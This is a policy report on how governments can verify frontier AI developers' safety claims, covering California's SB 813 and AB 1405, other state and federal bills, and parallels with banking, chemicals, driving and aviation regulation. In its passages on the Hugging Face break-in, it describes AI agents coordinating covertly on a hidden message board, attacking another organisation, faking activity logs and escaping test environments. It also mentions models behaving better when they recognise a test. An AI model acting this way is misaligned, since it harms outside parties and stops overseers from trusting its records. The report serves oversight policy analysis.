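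SB 813 allows a verifier to charge a reasonable market rate to the developer it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

Access to the company's information matters at least as much as the fee, and SB 813 gives verifiers no right to it, so they see only what the developer agrees to show them. The Illinois law is stronger on this point, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing. From 2028, auditors in Illinois can see all the material they reasonably need. They must report any important departure from the law, with the company's explanation, and assess the company's internal controls. State officials can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would go further and give verifiers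 prompt access to unredacted documents and to staff.

A government also needs a way to remove bad verifiers. Under SB 813, the agency must write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier that misrepresents its findings, hides a conflict of interest, keeps poor records or has weak cybersecurity. A companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more widely. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the same agency must open a public register of auditors by January 2029, after which auditors must register to sell the audits the law covers. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

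AB 1405 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could join the company soon after the audit ends.

### Where the bills stand

Accounts of SB 813 conflict because the bill changed so much. The first version, in 2025, gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits if a private body approved by the attorney general certified their models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By the summer of 2026, the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission to set safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final version has no commission.

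California's legislature passed a revised SB 813, without the proposed immunity, on 30 August 2026. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September, together with AB 1405. Weil had written in July that SB 813 had failed. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as creating a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. No developer has to hire a verifier. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

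*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes similar efforts elsewhere. Connecticut's new AI law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. In Congress, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2026). The bill grew out of the June discussion draft and would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal officials. Federal AI legislation was still stalled on 10 September, according to MLex (2026).

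| Law or bill | Who approves the verifier | What it means for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | They may hire an approved verifier | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register with the same agency | They must use registered auditors for the audits it covers | Signed 9 September 2026; register due by January 2029 |
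| Connecticut pilot | Consumer protection department, for up to five organisations | Certification helps them in court without fully protecting them | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody, but the law sets qualifications | Large developers need a yearly audit | Signed 6 July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A federal licensing body | The largest developers must hire a licensed verifier | Introduced 23 July 2026; not yet law in September |

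Illinois will require developers to be audited but will have no list of approved auditors. California will have a list of approved verifiers, though developers will not have to use one. Illinois auditors could seek California's approval, but California's agency may still be processing its first applications when the Illinois audits begin, so the earliest auditors will probably start without it.

### The case for auditors

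Auditors could check the evidence that developers have good reason to keep out of their public reports. Brundage and colleagues argue in their paper on frontier AI auditing that an auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, much as accountants do for company finances. The government then doesn't need to employ all the experts needed to interpret the evidence, and the public doesn't have to rely on a company's assessment of itself.

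They want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the company stores its weights carelessly, gives it too much internal access or ignores staff who raise concerns. An audit of the company would also cover models that it never releases, which are the hardest for officials to see.

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level, which requires more confidential information and a wider look at the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels aren't possible yet. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception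 by the company, but a legislature that requires audits now can't expect them to catch a developer determined to lie.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. But their limits on what audits can achieve make the case more credible than a simple sales pitch would be. Weil is also one of the listed authors, although he objects strongly to the way current bills would organise the work. (The paper notes that authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.)

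### When companies choose their own referees

Weil objects that developers would usually choose the verifier as well as pay it. A verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. Competition between verifiers, which is supposed to improve their work, could then lower their standards. Weil compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated.

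Letting companies choose their own verifiers can lead to unsafe approvals even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five verifiers, the maximum in Connecticut's pilot, and each has an independent 30% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe company. That company has a 30% chance of approval if the state picks the verifier, but an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) if it can try one after another until one approves it. California's ban on fees that depend on the result would not prevent this. Requiring companies to disclose every verifier they had approached would help, and officials could apply that rule without understanding any of the assessments.

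Brundage and colleagues anticipate much of the objection. They recommend standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop around for auditors, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying for audits. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on one developer for its income.

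Weil doubts that supervising outside verifiers can solve the problem, because a government that could tell good technical assessments from bad ones would have little need to outsource them. This is only partly right, because officials can check for undisclosed payments, missing records and job offers without being able to test a model. They could also have a second verifier repeat a random sample of assessments and investigate when the two disagree. But if all the verifiers share the same mistaken method, these checks won't reveal it.

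Weil would give the job of checking developers' claims to insurers, whose money would be at stake under compulsory liability insurance. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay out. Because some catastrophes are too large to insure, Weil would also make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight for the most extreme risks. For those risks, the government would still need someone who could judge the assessments.

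Finding enough qualified auditors is another difficulty. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, four business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked resources and common standards. The groups had opposed AB 1405 and had reason to stress the problem, but Brundage and colleagues also say the supply of auditors must grow quickly without a loss of quality.

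### Eighteen days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outside experts can find and how much that depends on their terms of access. Although no law required OpenAI to let them in, it invited them, gave them records that no outsider could otherwise have seen, and agreed with them on what they would examine.

According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found the faked activity logs. An official could not have learned any of this from OpenAI's first public statement.

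But their investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, about a month before that period began, and traced the attack to its own agents only after it ended. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about what the company knew and when.

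| Question | Could the investigators examine it? | What answering it takes |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agents behave and communicate? | Yes, for the 18 days | AI expertise and access to the logs |
| What happened before 26 June? | No | The same, for the earlier period |
| How well had OpenAI's safeguards worked? | No | Security expertise and company records |
| Did the company respond well to what it knew? | No | Mostly emails, meeting records and interviews |

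Some of the excluded questions take less AI expertise to answer than the ones the investigators answered. A lawyer can ask who saw the warnings in May, whom they told and why the tests continued. California's attorney general can pursue those questions with a subpoena, which neither METR nor Redwood could issue. A government short of experts might therefore have outside specialists study the models while its own lawyers question the managers. That works only if the specialists must share what they find and the company can't choose which period they see.

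According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and did part of the work with a model from the same family as the attackers. Under SB 813, California must consider whether a verifier depends operationally on the company it assesses. An investigator that can't afford to read the logs without the company's help seems to depend on it in at least one way, even if it reaches its conclusions independently. If California refuses every verifier in that position, it may have few left to approve.

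METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were also voluntary. Anthropic's policy proposal in June would make some of this access mandatory. An evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models, question the company and publish a review. The review would also judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. This would give officials a specialist's opinion on the unpublished evidence without requiring them to see it.

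### Would only continuous supervision work?

A more demanding view is that occasional reports and audits can't work at all, so a government has to supervise each frontier developer continuously. Kwon and Casper do not go that far, but their account of how internal models change is the best argument for it. Suppose a company assesses a model in January. In February, it trains the model on its own code every day, connects it to new tools and lets it direct other models. By March, the model may be able to do far more than the assessment described. If the company considers each change too small to matter, it never has to report any of them.

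Quarterly summaries don't solve this, since the model may have changed by the time anyone reads them. An internal model also may not have a release date that could trigger an inspection. Staff might start by experimenting with it and gradually come to rely on it, without anyone deciding to "deploy" it. Inspectors inside the company could watch this happen. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site, with live access to monitoring data.

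Continuous supervision requires the experts that governments lack, but it might still be possible because there are so few frontier developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models. If the 38 people in the office's safety team covered five developers, each developer would have seven or eight supervisors. With the 160 people that Pour Demain recommends, each would have 32. That is a lot of experts for a government to recruit, but far fewer than the developers employ.

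Supervisors who spend years with one company may also come to share its view of the risks, or hope to work there. Rotating them would reduce that danger, but each new supervisor would have to learn the company's systems.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a middle way that needs fewer people. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated monitoring would track daily changes. Each audit would state the conditions under which its conclusions held, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. In the example above, connecting the model to new tools could end the January assessment automatically, so the company could not keep relying on it by calling the change small.

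Having assessments lapse under set conditions looks more realistic than placing inspectors in every office, but choosing those conditions still takes judgement. A company might try to negotiate conditions so loose that its assessments would never lapse. Officials could at least count how often each company's assessments lapse, and ask for an explanation if one company's never do.

### What if the systems outrun their overseers?

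Audits and continuous supervision work only if a skilled person with enough access can tell whether a developer's account is true. That may stop being the case as models improve. A developer can't disclose an ability that its tests didn't reveal, and an auditor who repeats those tests will miss it too. More documents won't help if the people who wrote them didn't understand the model.

In February, OpenAI had no definitive way to measure whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods. By the summer, its agents were producing more activity than people could review, and some of the logs were false. Investigators needed an AI model to help them understand what other AI models had done. If that model makes the same mistakes as the models under investigation, or hides their behaviour, an honest human auditor could sign a misleading report.

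Outsiders can check many useful disclosures without understanding the model, because the disclosures are about the company. They can establish whether monitoring software was running, whether a test environment had internet access, how many agents were active and who had the authority to stop them. OpenAI had not run its monitoring software on the July tests, and an inspector could have discovered that without knowing what the agents were capable of. Outsiders could still check such facts if models became much harder to understand, but the facts show only that a safeguard was in place, not that it would stop a more capable model.

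Another reply is that overseers will have better AI too. Verifiers could use models from several developers, so that one model's blind spot is less likely to affect the whole investigation. They would need money for those models and access to strong ones. The leading developers keep their best models to themselves for a time, so a verifier may have to examine a new model with an older, weaker one.

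A government could also decide in advance what happens when neither the developer nor the verifier can tell whether a model is safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that independent experts test the most powerful models and that the government block or reverse the release of any that fail, as aviation regulators do with unsafe aircraft. Under such a rule, a developer that couldn't show its model was safe would have to wait to release it. But the developer could still use the model internally, and OpenAI's agents were running internally when they attacked Hugging Face.

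## How have simple rules and self-reporting worked in other industries?

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. But governments have spent decades regulating banks, factories, cars and aircraft whose owners or makers knew more about them than officials did. Some of those rules relied on a single number and others on companies' own reports, and researchers have tested how well several of them worked.

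### Bank capital: one ratio or millions of calculations

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators can measure whether a bank has enough of it in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ (each asset × its risk weight, added up)

Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, set a risk weight of 50% for mortgages and 100% for business loans in 1988. Suppose two banks each have $4 billion in capital and $100 billion in assets, but one holds only mortgages and the other only business loans. Both have a leverage ratio of 4%, but the mortgage bank has a risk-weighted ratio of 8% and the business lender 4%.

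An official can work out a bank's leverage ratio from its accounts without knowing much about its loans. The risk-weighted capital ratio was not much harder to work out under Basel I, which had only five risk weights. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate risks with their own models if supervisors approved the models. The number of calculations at a large bank rose from fewer than ten to several million.

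In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England asked whether this extra detail had helped. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee, by keeping it at a constant angle of sight instead of calculating its path. They studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 failed or needed a government rescue. These 37 had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly.

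*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) reports a fuller version of the test, covering 116 banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed. For each of 11 measures, it identifies the cut-off that best separated the banks that failed from those that survived. For the leverage ratio, that cut-off was 4.15%, which would have flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. The gap for the risk-weighted ratio was only about 22 points.

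The two studies are not independent, because the 2012 speech used early results from the same research project. Neither directly tests the banks' own models, since the banks were still reporting their risk-weighted ratios under Basel I. When Haldane and Madouros looked at about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, they found the opposite result, that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not.

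They offered two explanations. Small banks may have simpler risks that are easier to weigh correctly. Alternatively, US regulators already enforced a minimum leverage ratio, and the ratio may have stopped working there because banks had a reason to meet the minimum while taking more risk. Aikman and colleagues also found that the ratio worked less well for American banks.

### Why ignoring information can help

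It seems odd that a measure could improve by leaving out how risky a bank's loans are. Aikman and colleagues explain this with a standard result from statistics:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

A method's error has three parts: bias, which comes from oversimplifying; variance, which comes from estimates that depend on the particular data used; and noise, which no method can remove. A complex model has low bias but many quantities to estimate. With little data, it fits accidents of the past as if they were lasting patterns, and its variance can add more error than its lower bias removes.

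Haldane and Madouros tried to predict bank failures using five standard indicators of a bank's health. With data on only 100 banks, a model that combined all five predicted failures worse than any single indicator did, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, the combined model beat that assumption but still did worse than a single measure of how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank held.

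Simple methods do best when data are scarce and extreme events are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, which is a good argument against relying on an elaborate formula for catastrophic risk. But a legislature would still need to know which simple measure to use. Researchers found the 4.15% cut-off by looking back at 42 failures, and several of the other simple measures they tried predicted those failures poorly. Nobody yet has the data on AI catastrophes needed to test whether training compute predicts them better than revenue or research spending does.

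A compute threshold also serves a different purpose from a leverage ratio. A leverage ratio makes banks hold capital, which absorbs losses whatever causes them, so a bank with more capital is safer even if its regulator has misjudged its loans. Training compute provides no such protection and is more like a bank's total assets, which help a supervisor decide which banks to watch.

Haldane and Madouros also expected simple rules to require experts. They wanted a shorter rulebook and fewer supervisors, but those supervisors would need much more experience to choose good rules of thumb and notice what the rules miss.

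### What banks did once the measure mattered

The strongest evidence against letting companies assess their own risks comes from Germany. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the gradual introduction of Basel II there. Banks moved their loans to the new system one group at a time, as supervisors approved each model. Two banks lending to the same company might therefore both have estimated its chance of default within a year, when only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement.

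Banks reported a 22% to 29% lower chance of default for the same company in the same year when that estimate determined how much capital they had to hold. The difference was greatest where banks had most to gain from a low estimate. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans covered by the new system, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. If regulators had based the capital requirement on actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

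Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when they moved them to the new system. The problem was worst for new loans. Behn and colleagues conclude that the rule changed the banks' incentives, which in turn affected how well the models worked. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

Frontier developers have a similar incentive, because their own test results determine which safeguards their safety frameworks require. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed. German supervisors at least had to approve a bank's model before the bank could use it, and could later compare its estimates with thousands of actual defaults. California's officials don't approve a developer's tests and have no comparable record to check the results against.

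Banks can also get around simple ratios. When American supervisors set capital targets based on total assets in the 1980s, many banks replaced safe assets with riskier ones that paid more. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2020), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, found the same response to a newer leverage rule for the largest American banks. Compared with other banks, those covered by the rule moved into riskier securities, starting when regulators finalized it in 2014, four years before it took effect. But the New York Fed's version of the study, by Morgan, Choi and Holcomb, adds that the covered banks did not become riskier overall, because the rule also led those it constrained most to raise much more capital.

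*The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation* (Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira, 2026) compares changes in bank rules in 21 economies since 1995 and finds support for complex rules when they are also strict. A language model ranked the changes by how tightly each constrained banks and how much work it created for them. Changes that were both strict and complex reduced a common measure of risk to the financial system by about 22% over two years. Strict but simple changes also reduced it at first, but the improvement disappeared within a year. Complex rules that were not strict brought costs without a similar benefit. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, and the results depend partly on the language model's rankings, but they fit the idea that banks get around simple rules faster.

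These findings can be reconciled. A simple measure can predict failure very well until a company's obligations depend on it, which gives the company a reason to manipulate it. Haldane and Madouros examined which measure would have predicted failure, mostly among banks that had no such reason to manipulate the leverage ratio, while Ellis and colleagues studied what happened after regulators changed the rules and banks responded.

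Using a few different measures together makes evasion harder. For example, a bank that buys riskier assets to get around a leverage ratio will look worse on a risk-weighted ratio. In *The more the merrier*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) applied simple cut-offs to global banks' figures from 2005 and 2006, separately and in combination. Their results supported using a small set of different requirements.

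Regulators can also set a simple minimum for a complex model's estimates. In a simulation by Aikman and colleagues, models fitted to only five years of data produced capital requirements that were too low after calm periods. When the researchers kept the estimated chance of default from falling below half its historical average, losses exceeded capital only on the riskiest loans.

### Toxic chemicals: publishing the numbers and writing the plans

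In 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how many pounds of it they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The law did not require factories to cut their releases. Officials had to choose the chemicals and the reporting thresholds, but they did not need to know how each factory could cut its pollution.

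Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Publicity seems to have been part of the reason. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. But other environmental laws were also becoming stricter, so the inventory can't account for the whole decline.

Some of the reported decline was not real. Factories usually estimated their releases instead of measuring them. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the readings. They also checked the first digits of both sets of numbers, which should follow a known pattern. For lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, only the monitor readings did.

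The reporting threshold also made the data misleading. A factory that used slightly less of a chemical could fall below the threshold and stop reporting, so its recorded releases dropped to zero even if its real ones had barely changed. The economist Lori Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. A compute threshold could mislead in the same way as training becomes more efficient.

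Several states went beyond disclosure and made factories write plans for using or releasing less of these chemicals. Coglianese and Crum recommend this approach, called management-based regulation, for AI, and cite a 2007 study by Bennear as evidence that it can work. Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those in the 14 states with planning laws to those elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Plants that had to plan cut their releases by about 30% more than the others. The difference faded after roughly six years, perhaps because the plants had already made the cheapest improvements.

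The result is striking because the laws generally did not require factories to carry out their plans. Having to look for waste was often enough, since a factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it. In Massachusetts, a state-licensed planner had to certify each plan, so the state relied on outside expertise, much as California hopes to do with AI verifiers. Bennear's data came from the companies' own reports to the inventory, but factories in every state filed the same forms, so misreporting would explain the result only if the planning laws had changed how factories reported.

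Coglianese and Crum also cite a study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators made food companies identify and control the points where contamination could occur, though they add that good results are never guaranteed. Both cases are encouraging for AI safety frameworks, but making an AI model safer may delay its developer by months, whereas a factory could often save money by following its plan. Bennear could also count pounds of pollution every year, while nobody has a similar count of how much risk a safety framework removes.

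### Automated driving: crashes without miles

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars that steer and control their speed while a human supervises. Companies had to report a crash involving a supervised system if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the impact and, for example, someone died or an airbag went off. They did not have to decide whether the software was to blame, which makes the duty much easier to apply than the deception test in California's AI incident law.

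NHTSA has used the reports to find patterns. In October 2024, it began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency's engineers still had to recognize what the crashes had in common, but nobody had to predict the problem.

The reports did not show which company's cars were safest. When NHTSA published the first ten months of data in 2022, Teslas accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. But Tesla had many such cars on the road, and the order did not require companies to report how far their cars had driven with the system on. Tesla's cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often had to wait for a customer to complain, so a manufacturer could appear safer because it knew about fewer of its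 cars' crashes.

Even Tesla missed many crashes. NHTSA later found that the company mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had gone off, which happens in only about 18% of crashes reported to police. In August 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many of its reports months late.

A worse failure involved Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency, plus a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The omission was hard to hide because the crash took place on a public street, with an injured victim, emergency crews and video. If an AI agent escapes a test environment inside a company, however, the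 only evidence may be the company's own logs.

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in April 2025, with the changes taking effect that June. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a car needed towing. The change reduces paperwork but makes later figures harder to compare with earlier ones, since a drop in reported crashes could mean only that fewer crashes qualify.

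The missing mileage data is the most useful warning for frontier AI. A developer that reported eight agent escapes could be more dangerous than one that reported 80, if it ran a hundredth as many agents. An AI reporting law could avoid this problem by requiring each developer to state how many agents it ran and for how long.

### Aviation: certification by Boeing's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new airliner is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this system, supervised by an FAA office of about 45.

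Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the tail's horizontal stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed the software to act at lower speeds.

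The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but few of its staff understood how it had changed. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew about the more powerful version, while key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent the agency updated safety documents describing the change. An international panel of aviation regulators also found that separate groups had each received only fragments of the information about MCAS, which made it hard for anyone at the FAA to see how the system affected the whole aircraft.

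A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized employees who answered said they had felt potential undue pressure.

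Delegation did not always keep the FAA from learning what it needed to know, and flying became far safer over the decades the agency used it. But delegation works only if the regulator has enough expertise to choose which decisions to keep. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the 737 MAX met its rules. The agency had to understand MCAS to decide whether it could safely delegate the review of it.

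*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) presents aviation as a good model for AI because its software standards require developers to document their work at every stage, so that outsiders can check it. But documents can fall behind the product, as they did with the 737 MAX. An AI developer could repeat Boeing's mistake, and much faster, if it gives a model new tools after its risk assessment. The EU's AI safety team is also smaller than the FAA office that supervised only Boeing.

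Kierans and colleagues describe a similar weakness in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Companies followed formal safety procedures while avoiding what one study called "uncomfortable knowledge". A regulator that checks only whether a company followed its procedures will probably miss what the company has avoided learning.

### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Simple rules and self-reporting worked best when officials could measure the outcomes they cared about, those outcomes happened often enough to show patterns, and companies could not easily improve the figures without improving safety. None of the industries fully met all three conditions. Frontier AI comes closer to meeting them for small failures than for catastrophes.

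| Case | What officials could measure | How much evidence built up | How a company could look safer than it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank leverage | Capital and total assets | 42 failures among 116 large banks | Buy riskier assets |
| Toxic releases | Pounds released, usually estimated | Yearly reports from thousands of factories | Change its estimates or fall below the threshold |
| Automated driving | Crashes, but not miles driven | Hundreds of crashes a year | Report late or leave out details |
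| Boeing's certification | Whether documents met the rules | Two crashes, after certification | Fail to update the documents |
| Small AI agent failures | Escapes and unauthorized access, if the developer looks for them | Dozens at one developer within months | Monitor less |
| AI catastrophe | Only indirect signs, such as test results | None so far | Choose easier tests |

Escapes by AI agents and unauthorized access can be counted, like car crashes, and governments could learn a great deal by counting them the same way at every developer. But nobody knows how well these small failures predict large ones. A developer could fix everything that lets agents escape from tests and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

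AI test results can also be distorted because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. The other industries did not have this problem, since measuring a chemical, for example, does not change it.

Combining a simple minimum requirement with the company's own risk assessment, as in the banking simulation, would suit frontier AI better than using either alone. A law could let developers assess their own risks but require them to monitor every internal test of AI agents, however low they estimated the risk to be. However, whoever set the minimum for AI would have much less evidence than the banking researchers, who had a long record of defaults.

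## How do these rules cope when the risks change?

Any minimum requirement a government sets for AI developers today will probably need changing within a few years. The frontier AI laws differ in who must notice that a rule has stopped working and who can fix it.

### Four ways to revise a rule

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act. Many EU laws let the Commission use such acts to amend or add to their less essential parts, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission can't use a delegated act to redefine a serious incident or ban a new kind of system.

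California's Department of Technology can only advise. In yearly reports starting in 2027, it must consider whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine whom the law covers. It doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, the one that caused trouble in 2026.

Even when the department spots a problem, the state may take a long time to act. Suppose engineers find in February 2027 that a dangerous ability takes much less computing power to train than before. The department describes this in its report of January 2028, the legislature passes a bill that August, and the new law takes effect in January 2029. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the computing power needed for that ability will by then have fallen to about an eighth of its February 2027 level. Legislators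 can act before the report, and with a two-thirds vote they can bring a law into force at once, but someone has to convince them that the matter is urgent.

New York gives its officials more power by letting the state's AI office write rules that add reporting duties. The office could respond to a new danger within months, provided its staff know what to ask developers for. The law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so there is no record yet of how the office uses this power.

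New legislation can change any of these rules, and it isn't always slow. The EU amended its AI Act on 8 July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed the package. Among other changes, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Legislators needed no technical advice to see that harm. But the ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so enforcers will need to be able to judge safeguards.

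| Route | Who must notice the change | What they must know | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission | How much computing power dangerous abilities now take | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object |
| California's yearly report | The Department of Technology | Whether the definitions still cover the right developers | The legislature, which may ignore the report |
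| New York rulemaking | The state's AI office | Which new facts to demand from developers | The Department of Financial Services |
| New legislation | Legislators, or whoever persuades them | Enough to define the new danger | The legislature, usually with the governor or president |

### The EU's threshold from 2023

The EU's compute threshold is the best test so far of whether regulators who can easily revise a rule will do so. The threshold dates from 2023, and in February 2026 the Commission put a review of it on an internal list of the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis. The Commission gave low priority to another item on the list, the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that meant no action during the year.

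Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the existing threshold in the following months.

The Commission already had the legal power to act, so the law did not cause the delay. But Bertuzzi points to a tension between keeping a rule current and keeping it predictable. A developer may plan a training run when one threshold applies and release the model after the threshold has changed. The Commission also has to settle what the threshold is for before it can decide whether to raise or lower it.

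Raising the compute threshold would do nothing about dangerous models that are efficient enough to fall below it already. The Commission has to designate those models one at a time, and it needs good criteria to do so. A small office might understandably still review the threshold before the criteria for designating models, because the threshold affects more companies.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

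The first big push to revise California's SB 53 came from OpenAI, which the law regulates. On 21 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in became public, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law. It was the first major developer to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

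OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Governor Newsom signed it, so people looked for a motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

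Whether the proposal would shield OpenAI from competition depends largely on the revenue test. If the new duties covered only developers with revenue above $500 million, as most of SB 53's do, they would burden OpenAI and its biggest rivals but spare start-ups. A start-up would be affected only if legislators lowered the threshold or the company grew past it. Kimura also accepts that the rules could protect OpenAI's position and still be necessary. Even if officials can't judge the safety argument, they can work out which companies the rules would burden.

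Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI's past lobbying, welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

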